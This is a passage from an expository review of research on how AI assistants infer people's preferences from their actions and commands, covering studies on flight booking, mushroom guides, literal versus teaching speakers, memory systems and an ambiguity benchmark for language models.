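| A laid table | Well |
| An empty table | As badly as possible, always choosing what they like least |
| Nothing | By following fixed habits |
| Doing exactly what they in fact do | By taking the highest immediate reward |

Visiting more environments doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

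Complexity doesn't explain why nobody believes the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They proved that reversing both the values and the planning, as in the second row, barely changes this length. They also proved that, in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the last two rows are about as simple as any description that fits.

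They argued, but did not prove, that the description most people would find reasonable is much more complex, because it has to specify which behaviours are biases and how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people's preferences must include how much of each price was bias, and people's judgments about such things differ between cultures and even change with the order of the questions.

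The argument is weakest at its unproved step. A reasonable description of a person can be complex and still be part of the shortest program that generates their behaviour, if their brain works at all as the description says. The same kind of argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, because one could put the whole of history into the initial conditions and leave nothing for the laws to explain. Yet physicists seem to find simplicity useful.

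The result about reversal is firmer, but it shows only that the original and reversed descriptions are close in length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits would make the reversed description about a thousand times less likely. The theorem doesn't guarantee a difference that large, or even that the reversed description is longer. Simplicity may help distinguish the two more than Armstrong and Mindermann allow, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that the difference in length is large enough.

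They answer that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. CLIPS has a strong one built in. All 33 of its values for β are positive, so its hypotheses include careless planners but nobody who works against their own goals. This assumption seems safe. CLIPS also assumes that people's mistakes are random, which is less safe because many human errors are systematic.

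*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses the same problem in training language models on people's judgments. It varies the assumed level of rationality instead of fixing it, and reinterprets people's choices where psychological experiments have found them to be less rational. The paper acknowledges that this risks paternalism. For example, an assistant that treats the person's detour round the rug as a mistake will "correct" it by walking across.

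Another possibility is to look at how the person reached their decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might tell which she wants. A household assistant can't inspect anyone's reasoning, but it can ask. In the formal model, the answer is more behaviour that fits any reward function, so taking it at face value is also a normative assumption, though most people would gladly let an assistant make it.

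All of these arguments assume that the person has a stable reward function. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) disputes this, arguing that experience and social life keep reshaping what people prefer. It gives the example of someone who chooses rock music at one time and electronic music at another. A method that looks for one fixed set of preferences behind both choices will fail, however well it models the person's mistakes.

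## Does a command reveal lasting preferences or only the task at hand?

When the assistant in the rug example heard "go to the door", its probability that the person wanted to protect the rug fell from 0.5 to 0.34. If the same person sends it to the kitchen the next day, the assistant has to decide whether to start from 0.34 or 0.5. People have to repeat themselves if it carries nothing over between tasks, but an assistant that carries everything over can mistake a hurried remark for a lasting preference.

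Two studies from 2022 approach this problem through the speaker's motives. People may choose their words only to get the present job done, or also to help the listener with later jobs, and the listener should draw different conclusions in each case.

### Why that flight?

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The request identifies a flight and also hints at why the customer wants it, because the customer could have called the same flight "the expensive one" instead.

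Their speaker model mixes two ways of choosing words:

P(words | reward function, options) = α × P_action(words | reward function, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | reward function)

In P_action, the customer finds the flight that suits them best and chooses words that would lead an ordinary instruction-following program to it. In P_reward, the customer describes what they like, whatever flights are on offer. The number α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, sets the balance between the two. At 1 the customer thinks only of the current booking, and at 0 only of describing their tastes. The assistant uses this model of the speaker to apply Bayes' rule after each request, so its estimate of the customer's reward function builds up over several bookings.

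In an invented example, a customer can choose an expensive JetBlue flight or one of two cheap flights with other airlines. The assistant thinks the customer is equally likely to be loyal to JetBlue or to prefer expensive flights, perhaps because a high price suggests comfort. Either kind of customer would want the JetBlue flight, and both "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it. Customers who think only of today's booking are equally likely to use either phrase, while customers who describe their tastes use the phrase that fits them 90 percent of the time. With α at 0.5, the loyal customer says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. For the other customer, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. An assistant that hears "the JetBlue flight" therefore concludes that the customer is loyal to JetBlue with probability 0.7.

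Earlier systems worked in two stages. They turned the words into an action, then inferred the person's reward function from the action alone, which amounts to setting α to 1. In the example, both kinds of customer want the same flight, so this assistant's estimate stays at 0.5 whichever phrase the customer uses. If JetBlue is the cheap option next month, the assistant can only guess what to book. Reward-rational choice can't tell the two kinds of customer apart here either, because the same flight satisfies both commands and so gives them equal value.

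Setting α to 0 also discards what the desired flight reveals about the customer's preferences. In one exchange from the study, the customer talked about price and stops, but the flight they wanted would also have suited someone who likes to arrive late. A listener that ignored the flight learned nothing about arrival times.

### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired up online workers as customer and assistant. The customer received a secret set of preferences, with a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of eight features such as airline, price and number of stops. In the first of six rounds, the customer described the flight they wanted from a set of three. In each later round, the assistant could either guess the best of three new flights or ask for another description. The pair gained 25 points for a correct guess and lost 100 for a wrong one and 20 for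 asking. Customers therefore had a reason to give descriptions that would also help the assistant in later rounds.

The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some customers only identified the flight they wanted ("i like the flight that is \$64"), some tried to describe everything they cared about, and many did a bit of both ("one stop that is short").

The researchers then had their program act as the assistant. They measured how often it picked the right flight in 1,000 new sets of three, using its estimate of the customer's preferences and no further instructions. The table gives averages over all rounds.

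| Listener | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 |
| Uses only the flight the words refer to (α = 1) | 52.8 |
| Uses only the words as a description (α = 0) | 57.8 |
| Uses both (α = 0.5) | 59.1 |
| Uses whichever of the two is better in each round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9 |

For comparison, a listener given the exact weights of two randomly chosen features, and nothing about the other six, would score 51.5 percent, and one given three would score 60.2 percent. A few requests were therefore nearly as informative to the full model as three of the eight preferences would have been.

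The full model scored 6.3 points higher than the action-only listener, which learns about preferences only through the chosen flight. It scored just 1.3 points higher than the description-only listener, so most of the benefit came from using the wording itself as evidence. Modelling how people choose their words also helped, as versions that inferred preferences directly from the words scored about 53 percent.

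The choice of flight became more useful for inferring preferences as the game went on. Customers tended to keep mentioning the same strong preferences, but each new flight they wanted revealed something about all eight features. This suggests that for an assistant that works with someone for months, wording is most valuable early on, and the person's choices gradually become as informative.

Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the two workers had understood each other best, so the results would probably be worse with less articulate customers. The listener also misidentified the requested flight about a quarter of the time, and each mistake distorted its estimate of the customer's preferences. The paper points out that even a correctly understood request can be ambiguous about preferences, since a customer who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" may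 like JetBlue or may just be identifying a cheap flight that happens to be JetBlue's.

### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

Sumers and colleagues, whose mushroom example separated instructions from descriptions, ask when a helpful speaker should use each. Their answer depends on the horizon, H, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the utterance, including the current one. When H is 1, the speaker is supervising a single choice. As H grows, the listener must make more choices alone, in situations the speaker can't see.

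An utterance is worth the average reward it brings over those choices:

Value = [present reward + (H − 1) × average future reward] / H

In their task, a green mushroom gets 2 points for its colour, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1, a plain cap adds 0 and stripes subtract 1. The nine kinds of mushroom range in value from −3 to 3, with an average of zero. A patch contains three different kinds, and the listener picks one.

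Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). A listener told to "take the spotted red one" gets the best mushroom there, so no other instruction could do better at this patch. The instruction is less useful elsewhere, because only a third of patches have a spotted red mushroom. At the rest, a literal listener picks at random from the other eight kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. The expected reward at a future patch is therefore 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/8 = 0.25. Even the best possible instruction, to take spotted green mushrooms, has an expected reward of only 0.75.

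The description "green is +2" is useless at the visible patch, where nothing is green, so the listener picks at random and gets −0.67 on average. But 64 of the 84 possible patches contain a green mushroom, and the listener's pick at those patches is worth 2 on average. At the other 20, the listener picks at random and gets −1 on average. The average across all 84 patches is (64 × 2 − 20)/84, or about 1.29, which falls to 1.28 because the listener in the model occasionally makes a poor choice.

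The table applies the formula to these two utterances and to "spotted is +1", a description that does help at the visible patch.

| Utterance | Visible patch | Future patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | **0.79** | **1.08** |

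As the horizon lengthens, the best utterance changes from an instruction to a description relevant to the visible patch, and then to a description irrelevant to it. Sumers and colleagues find the same pattern when they average over all 84 patches. When each patch has more mushrooms, instructions keep their advantage at longer horizons, because one feature is less likely to identify the best mushroom.

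A listener can also use the form of an utterance to infer how far to generalise from it. If helpful people give instructions when they are thinking about the present choice, an instruction is evidence that the speaker had a short horizon. Sumers and colleagues build a pragmatic listener that infers the speaker's horizon and reward function together, then averages over its uncertainty about the horizon. When it hears "take the spotted red one", it concludes mainly that this mushroom is better than the other two, whereas it expects the information that spots are good to apply elsewhere.

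By this reasoning, a request for forks and knives is weak evidence about how someone usually likes a table laid. It shows what they want the helper to do now, compared with the other things the helper could have been doing.

### Ninety-nine mushroom guides

To see whether people speak this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 participants to act as guides for imaginary tourists. Each tourist visited a patch that the guide could see, and then zero, one or three patches that the guide couldn't. The guides used menus to choose one instruction or one description for each of 28 tourists. After the researchers removed people who failed comprehension or attention checks, 99 participants and 2,772 utterances remained.

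The guides behaved much as the model predicts. They favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit several, and nearly all of them used both.

The researchers then gave the utterances to several artificial listeners. The table shows the average reward each would earn at a future patch. It also shows each listener's regret when it can learn from its own picks as well as the utterances. Regret is how much less reward the listener earns over 25 choices than it would by always picking the best mushroom.

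| Listener | Reward at a future patch | Regret over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Picking at random earns zero on average and perfect knowledge earns 1.75, so after one utterance the best listener earned a little over half of what perfect knowledge would. It did slightly better at future patches than the listener that knew the true horizon, which can happen only if participants didn't speak exactly as the model expects at each horizon. The difference is statistically reliable but very small, and when performance is measured by regret, the listener that knew the true horizon did slightly better.

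The gap between 0.79 and 0.94 came from the instructions. The listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.42 more than the literal listener on the 1,203 instructions, but 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions.

An instruction gives a literal listener no guidance when the named mushroom is missing, so almost any sensible inference about the reasons for the instruction is an improvement. A literal listener can also follow an instruction for too long. In the test with 25 choices, the guides gave good advice for one patch, but the listener kept taking the named mushroom whenever it saw one, even after experience suggested that something else was better. This was a common problem because 57 percent of the instructions named something other than the best kind of mushroom.

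The small loss on descriptions comes from expecting speakers to exaggerate. In the example above, the false claim "spotted is +2" would steer the listener more firmly towards spotted mushrooms, raising the expected reward from 0.77 to 0.99 at the visible patch and from 0.56 to 0.64 at future ones. A speaker who cared only about the listener's reward would therefore exaggerate, and a listener who expects this will suspect that the true value is different when told "spotted is +1". But participants nearly always described features truthfully, so the literal listener was right to believe them.

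Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, studied this preference for the truth in two further experiments, using a game that separates how true an utterance is from how useful it is. When truth and usefulness conflicted, people traded one off against the other instead of always putting the same one first. A better listener would therefore give more weight to a description's literal meaning, without treating it as certain.

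### Preferences that last by design

Both studies simplify the problem. The listener is given the relevant features in advance. It also assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of those features, so it can't represent a customer who prefers JetBlue for business trips and the cheapest airline for holidays. And each decision is a single choice among three options, without the planning that CLIPS handles in its mazes.

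Each speaker's preferences also stayed fixed throughout the game, a simplification that matters more for the question of lasting preferences. The listener had to work out what those preferences were, but never had to consider that a customer might want JetBlue today because of a voucher that expires tonight.

A single request may not show whether a customer has a lasting preference. Suppose an assistant initially thinks a customer is equally likely to have a lasting preference for JetBlue or a one-off reason to fly it, such as a voucher that is about to expire. Either would lead the customer to ask for JetBlue this time with probability 0.9, so the request leaves the odds at 50–50. Next month, after any voucher has expired, the customer would ask for JetBlue again with probability 0.9 if they have a lasting preference and 0.25 if they don't. A second request would therefore raise the probability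 of a lasting preference to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.25), or about 0.78. So unless the customer says something like "always" or "just this once", the assistant needs to see what they ask for when circumstances change.

The preferences were also random, unlike those of real people. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) adapted the flight game so that a language model had to infer what a user liked from the flights they chose, without any description of their preferences. With simulated users, whose preferences were again random, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended the right flight 45 percent of the time after one round and 51 percent after five. An exact Bayesian program improved from 58 to 81 percent, and people playing the assistant improved from 39 to 47 percent.

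Training helped a great deal. Google's small Gemma 2 model stayed at 37 percent over the five rounds, close to chance. After the researchers trained it to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including the wrong ones, it rose from 57 to 76 percent over the rounds. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it rose only from 50 to 61 percent. This is plausibly because the guesses show how confidence should grow with evidence, while the correct answers suggest that an assistant could know everything from the start. These models are old, so the gap they started with is weak evidence about current ones.

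When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the untrained models did well after one round but didn't improve after that. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as preferring cheap flights. An assistant can therefore seem to have learned what a customer wants when it has only assumed that they want what most customers want. Every method also did worse with people than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

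Researchers in robotics have developed the idea that words and actions provide different evidence. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations of a task to resolve ambiguous commands. *QuickLAP* (2025) covers cases where a person physically corrects a robot while speaking. A language model identifies which features the words refer to, then estimates how much the person wants the robot's reward function to change and how certain that estimate is. The system combines this with the evidence from the physical correction, so a vague remark changes the reward function less than a specific one.

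### What a request leaves open for today's assistants

The strongest evidence that current language models can infer little about a person's tastes from a request comes from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026). The paper tests models on requests such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich", which could be met by several actions, only one of which suits the user. On three collections of such requests, models that saw only the request chose the preferred action 50, 28 and 31 percent of the time. Adding more examples of the user's requests, without the preferred actions, made almost no difference.

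The CLIPR system asks the user a few questions beforehand and condenses the answers into a short list of rules. It scored 83, 48 and 67 percent on the three collections. The results varied a lot between language models, especially on the second collection, but the improvement was large on all three. The models had lacked information about the user that the requests didn't contain.

CLIPR assumes that preferences are stable, but a rule it infers can be broader than what the person said. In one of the published conversations, the system asked a participant whether they preferred a cold or hot drink with a meal, and they answered, "Cold, always." The resulting rule, "Always serve drinks cold," left out the meal, so an assistant that followed it would serve a cold drink at bedtime even if the person wanted a hot one.

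This kind of drift also shows up in tests of assistants with long-term memory, which keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether assistants can separate what a user wants in personal conversations from what they want at work. An assistant that stored its notes in a file carried a preference into the wrong setting in 26.9 percent of the paired cases. For example, a user asked it in a personal session to handle one task at a time. With three of the four language models tested, the assistant remembered this preference but not its setting, and still handled topics one at a time when the same user needed them organised at work.

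*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with preferences from real conversations. The models were asked open-ended questions on the same general subject as a user's preference, but in a different situation where the user hadn't asked for anything in particular. Each model answered every question ten times. All ten answers amounted to the same thing for about 6 percent of questions without memory, and for 34 percent with a memory system.

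When the models could read the entire conversation history instead of extracted notes, the figure was only 9.5 percent. The notes may have left out the context that limited a remark, or the remark may have been harder to notice in a full history, which also contained many unrelated conversations. The results fit both explanations. Tan and colleagues also excluded conversations that consisted mainly of rewriting, translation or summarising from the test, because such requests usually express temporary requirements, but the conversations real assistants handle are not filtered this way.

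Even a preference that applies everywhere may not last. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models keep up when a simulated user's preferences change over a long series of conversations. With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the current preference 28.5 percent of the time and chose the outdated one 29.5 percent of the time. A version of Google's Gemini 4 did much better, identifying the current preference 63.5 percent of the time and choosing the outdated one 19.5 percent of the time. Neither model did better with a far shorter record in which the change was implied, so the difficulty wasn't only in finding the relevant passage in a long history. GPT-6 Astra chose neither the old nor the new preference 42 percent of the time, so using outdated preferences explains only some of its errors.

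### Deciding what to keep

Some recent systems explicitly decide how broadly a user's correction applies. *MindMemOS* (2026) sorts corrections into those that apply only to the current task, those that apply in a particular kind of situation and those that apply in general. It stores situational corrections together with their conditions. It doesn't store corrections that apply only to the current task, but it can use them to remove an earlier note that wrongly treated a one-off request as a lasting preference.

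*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns people's corrections to AI agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing, into rules. The system discards instructions that concern only the present task, and it doesn't activate a rule if the correction's meaning or scope is unclear. Where possible, it also prepares an automatic check that the agent has followed the rule.

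The test used simulated users whose preferences had conditions and exceptions. After a period of corrections, the agents did new tasks with no further help. On one set of tasks, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the tested memory system violated a preference in 39 percent of its responses, compared with 82 percent for the best competing memory system and 100 percent with no memory. On travel-planning tasks, the figures were 13, 16 and 56 percent.

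Little of this improvement came from choosing which rules were relevant. Showing the agent only the relevant rules, rather than all of them, reduced violations by 1 to 5 percentage points. Checking and correcting the agent's work usually helped more on the first set of tasks. In a separate test based on one programmer's real corrections, six models followed 32 percent of the applicable preferences when given no rules and only 55 percent when given all of them. An assistant can therefore infer a lasting preference correctly and still fail to act on it.

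Zhou and colleagues also remind the agent that the user's latest instruction overrides any rule it has learned. This limits the damage from a mistaken rule when the new command addresses what the rule covers. But the shorter the command, the more the agent fills in from its rules, and a user who doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to mention an exception to it.

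## What happens when the assistant misjudges how the person speaks?

In the example with the red and blue keys, an assistant that expected people to leave things out at random brought both keys when told "Get the red key", while one that expected people to name everything they needed brought only the red one. Each would be right about some people, but an assistant often can't tell beforehand how carefully someone speaks, so it matters which mistake does more damage.

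### Two mistakes with different costs

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. Some people simply do what suits them, while others know that the robot is learning and try to teach it. The robot can assume either, so there are four combinations of person and robot. (Milli and Dragan call a robot that doesn't expect teaching "literal", but it still infers people's goals, so it does more than a literal listener.)

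In one example, a person can walk over grass or pavement, and the robot doesn't know whether the grass is allowed. If it is, someone who isn't teaching takes either route with equal probability, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the grass being allowed, and then the person takes the pavement. A robot that doesn't expect teaching lowers the probability to 1/3. A robot that does expect it lowers the probability to zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching, this certainty is unjustified, since they would have taken the pavement half the time even if the grass were allowed. If the person was teaching and the robot didn't expect it, the robot is only less sure than it could have been.

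The same thing happens with the keys. As before, the penalty is 4 for a missing key and 1 for an unneeded one, and the person is equally likely to need both keys or only the red one. A careful speaker names every key they need, and a casual speaker names a random selection of those keys. The table shows the average penalty.

| | Careful speaker | Casual speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant expects careful speech | 0 | 0.67 |
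| Assistant expects casual speech | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assistant that expects casual speech always brings both keys, so half the time it brings one the person doesn't need. The assistant that expects careful speech makes no mistakes with a careful speaker. But a casual speaker who needs both keys asks only for the red one a third of the time, and this assistant then fails to bring the blue one. Its average penalty with a casual speaker is 1/2 × 1/3 × 4, or 0.67.

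Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations come in this order, apart from possible ties, whenever the person and the robot share a payoff:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches and the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The person doesn't teach but the robot expects it.

The proof compares the four combinations of person and robot in three steps. A robot that expects teaching is, by definition, the best possible partner for a teacher, so a teacher does at least as well with it as with a robot that expects no teaching. With the robot that expects no teaching, a teacher by definition does at least as well as a non-teacher. That robot is the best possible partner for a non-teacher, who therefore does at least as well with it as with the robot that expects teaching. The person doesn't have to be a perfect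 teacher, as long as their efforts to teach don't make things worse.

The theorem shows which mistake is worse, but not which assumption an assistant should make. With the penalties in the table, expecting careful speech is better on average if more than a quarter of people speak carefully, because the assistant gains more when it is right about them than it loses when it is wrong about everyone else. If the penalty for a missing key were 12 instead of 4, that threshold would rise to three quarters. So an assistant needs to know how common careful speakers are and how bad it would be to leave something out.

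### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the theory on existing data from 60 people who had moved around a grid. They earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and stepping on a tile was either safe or lost them 2 points, depending on which of three colours it was. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, apparently to show that the tiles were safe.

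The robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, a robot that wrongly expected teaching did worse than one that failed to expect it. But the robot that expected teaching also did slightly worse with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. It had done better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real people differed from the model of a teacher.

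One difference was that only 70 percent of the people asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the non-teaching one. When the researchers simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching should still have been more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

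A more accurate model of people may not help an assistant infer what they want. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour, and it predicted people's moves far better but didn't improve the robot's guesses. They also show that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. In their example, a third of the people in each of two groups behave in a certain way, but the second group is twice as large, so someone who behaves this way has a 2/3 chance of belonging to it. A robot that knows the correct fraction but assumes the groups are equal in size puts the chance at 1/2. If the robot also wrongly believes that the second group behaves this way twice as often as the first, the two errors cancel and it arrives at 2/3. The accurate model would also have reached 2/3 with the right prior about group size, but an assistant's priors are rarely perfect,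 so its designers should test how well it infers what people want as well as how well it predicts what they will say.

The people in this experiment gave no commands. In the mushroom experiment, where guides did use words, a listener that expected help from them and inferred how far ahead they were thinking gained much more on instructions than it lost on descriptions. So the case against expecting helpful behaviour is weaker for language than for movement.

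### What people leave to a partner

The speaker in the basic Rational Speech Acts model chooses words for a literal listener, while the speaker in CLIPS has an efficient plan for both parties in mind.

In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) tested which of these ideas is closer to what people do. Participants saw a grid with five coloured shapes and knew which one was the target. They could walk to it themselves or send a partner one word, either a colour or a shape. Reaching the target earned 40 cents, each step cost 5 cents and the word was free. The partner was a program, though participants believed it was intelligent and wanted to help.

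In the simpler trials, a barrier sometimes made one of the shapes harder for the partner to reach. If that shape was a purple circle and the target was another circle, "circle" fitted both, but it made sense to ask the partner to fetch only the target. Participants used the ambiguous word 91 percent of the time in these trials, compared with 77 percent when the barrier was near them instead. A version of the Rational Speech Acts speaker model showed the opposite pattern, using the word 0 percent of the time with the barrier near the partner and 17.5 percent with it near the speaker. The model assumes the partner will consider both circles equally likely, so a barrier in front of the wrong one only increased the effort a misunderstanding would take.

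This supports the assumption in CLIPS that people rely on a sensible division of labour to fill in what they leave out. It counts against one simple version of the Rational Speech Acts model but not the whole family, since a modeler could have the imagined listener take effort into account. The evidence also comes from only 21 students, after exclusions. In harder trials, where several shapes still fitted each word after the barrier had ruled one out, participants picked the better word about 65 percent of the time, regardless of where the barrier was. An assistant that assumes people always find the most helpful word will therefore read too much into their choices when the scene is crowded.

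### What people think a robot needs to hear

People also choose their words according to what they think the listener can do. In *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication* (Scalise, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), participants looked at pictures of a cluttered table and wrote instructions for a robot butler called HERB, which had to move every cup to a tray. In a pilot with nine people, most began with something like "Place all cups in the tray". After the researchers explained that HERB has to search for a way to reach each cup and struggles when few routes are open, participants wrote long lists giving the order in which to move the cups.

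The same thing happened in a larger study with 50 people and three to seven objects. After learning about HERB's limits, participants switched almost entirely to complete lists, which they found more mentally demanding. When the researchers told them HERB could also follow looser guidance, such as moving one group of cups before another, some switched to that.

The task hadn't changed, and there is no reason to think that participants had begun to care more about the order of the cups; they had only changed their minds about the robot. If someone thinks HERB is clever, "Place all cups in the tray" probably means that HERB can work out the order, but if they know its limits, the same words might mean that the order hardly matters. An assistant that learned how people speak from the first group would misread the second.

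Effort limits how far people will adapt. Another 50 participants wrote instructions for tables with 24 objects, and most kept using general language even after they learned about HERB's limits. Complete lists became more common only when the researchers described the kinds of language they wanted, and even then were half as common as with the smaller tables. In a crowded scene, a person may therefore give a short command only because a fuller one is too much trouble.

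Later studies also find that people's expectations affect how much they say. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), people spoke in longer utterances from the first conversation if the robot began by explaining what it could do. In interviews for *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students described how they talked to human and AI tutors. Seven said they were more explicit with the AI because they expected a human to infer more of what they needed. Three were less explicit with the AI, and one of them expected it to "organize my thoughts for me". The seven probably leave out less when they type to an AI, so an omission by one of them is better evidence that they don't want the missing thing than an omission by one of the three. An assistant can't tell from a single short prompt which kind of student wrote it.

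The assistant's mistakes can also change how people speak. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a person at a desk who tells a robot, "It's dark in here." In the evening this means turning on the lamp, and in the early morning it means opening the curtains. If the robot silently does the wrong one, the person has to notice, undo it and ask again more bluntly. In an experiment with 32 people, participants found that a robot that silently got things right took the least effort to work with. When a robot silently got things wrong, they had to find and repair the misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people switched from hints to direct requests to make sure that a robot understood, and found this more tiring. An assistant that misreads hints may therefore hear fewer of them, and if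 it then concludes that the person always says exactly what they mean, it will have overlooked its own part in making them speak that way.

### When the speaker turns out to be unreliable

An assistant can handle this variety by starting with a guess about how someone speaks and revising it as the results come in. People do this to some extent. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, had 96 people play a game in which a speaker named one feature of a shape and the player had to pick the right shape. For example, "triangle" might fit both a red triangle and a blue one. The speaker could have said "blue" but had no way to say "red", so a thoughtful speaker who says "triangle" means the red one. Players met one speaker who always chose words this way and another who picked any true word at random.

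Most players chose the red triangle with both speakers, but their confidence rose over time with the thoughtful one and fell with the random one. This makes sense. Even a speaker who picks words at random says "triangle" twice as often for the red triangle as for the blue one, because the red one has only one possible word and the blue one has two. Red is therefore still the better guess, but it is right only two times in three. Mayn (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* that about a quarter of the players didn't adapt at all.

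The same group then built a game closer to real instructions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a test for language models called Build What I Mean. A builder places coloured blocks on a grid by following written instructions from two simulated speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number of blocks. One instruction might ask for a red stack of three blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it. The natural guess is that the yellow stack is also three blocks high, because people usually mention a change.

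This guess is always right with Pia but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases with Lisa. In an earlier version for human players, it was wrong every time with Lisa, and Mayn reports that some players decided she was being uncooperative. After each structure, the builder learns what the speaker had in mind, so it can discover that it can trust what Lisa says but not what her omissions seem to imply.

Bila and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 after dropping three other models in a pilot. DeepSeek-R1 made too many mistakes on clear instructions, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Grok-4.1 reported complete confidence whether or not the instruction was missing anything. The remaining three had therefore already shown some awareness of ambiguity. They all date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for their successors.

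In the first experiment, each model rated its confidence in every structure from 1 to 4, over 30 sessions. When the instructions were complete, all three models built more than 95 percent of the structures correctly and gave high confidence ratings with both speakers. The table shows the results for incomplete instructions.

| Model | Natural guess with Pia | Natural guess with Lisa | Drop in confidence with Lisa |
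|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 92% | 0.1 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini distinguished between the speakers, but Claude barely did. GPT-5.1's confidence recovered quickly when it moved from Lisa to Pia, whereas Gemini's low confidence in Lisa carried over to Pia.

Claude had no better option with Lisa than the natural guess, although the middle column may seem to suggest otherwise. When Lisa leaves out a colour, the previous colour is right a third of the time, while each of the other four is right only a sixth of the time if they are equally likely. When she leaves out a height, the true height is the same as before, one block more or one block less, so another guess does no better on average. As in the game with the triangles, a builder should keep guessing the same way but become less confident. By that standard, Claude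 made reasonable guesses but was too confident in them.

### When to pay for an answer

Low confidence is useful only if the builder can act on it. In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction and get a short, correct answer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5.

If a builder guesses and is right with probability p, its expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If it asks and then builds correctly, it scores 10 − 5 = 5. Guessing is better when 20p − 10 is more than 5, which means that p has to be above 0.75. (A builder that sometimes fails even with the answer should guess a little more readily. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time after asking, the threshold is 0.65.)

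Once the builder knows the speakers, it should act on the natural guess with Pia, because that guess is certain to be right and asking would lose 5 points. It should always ask Lisa, because the natural guess is right with her only a third of the time, for an expected loss of 3.3 points.

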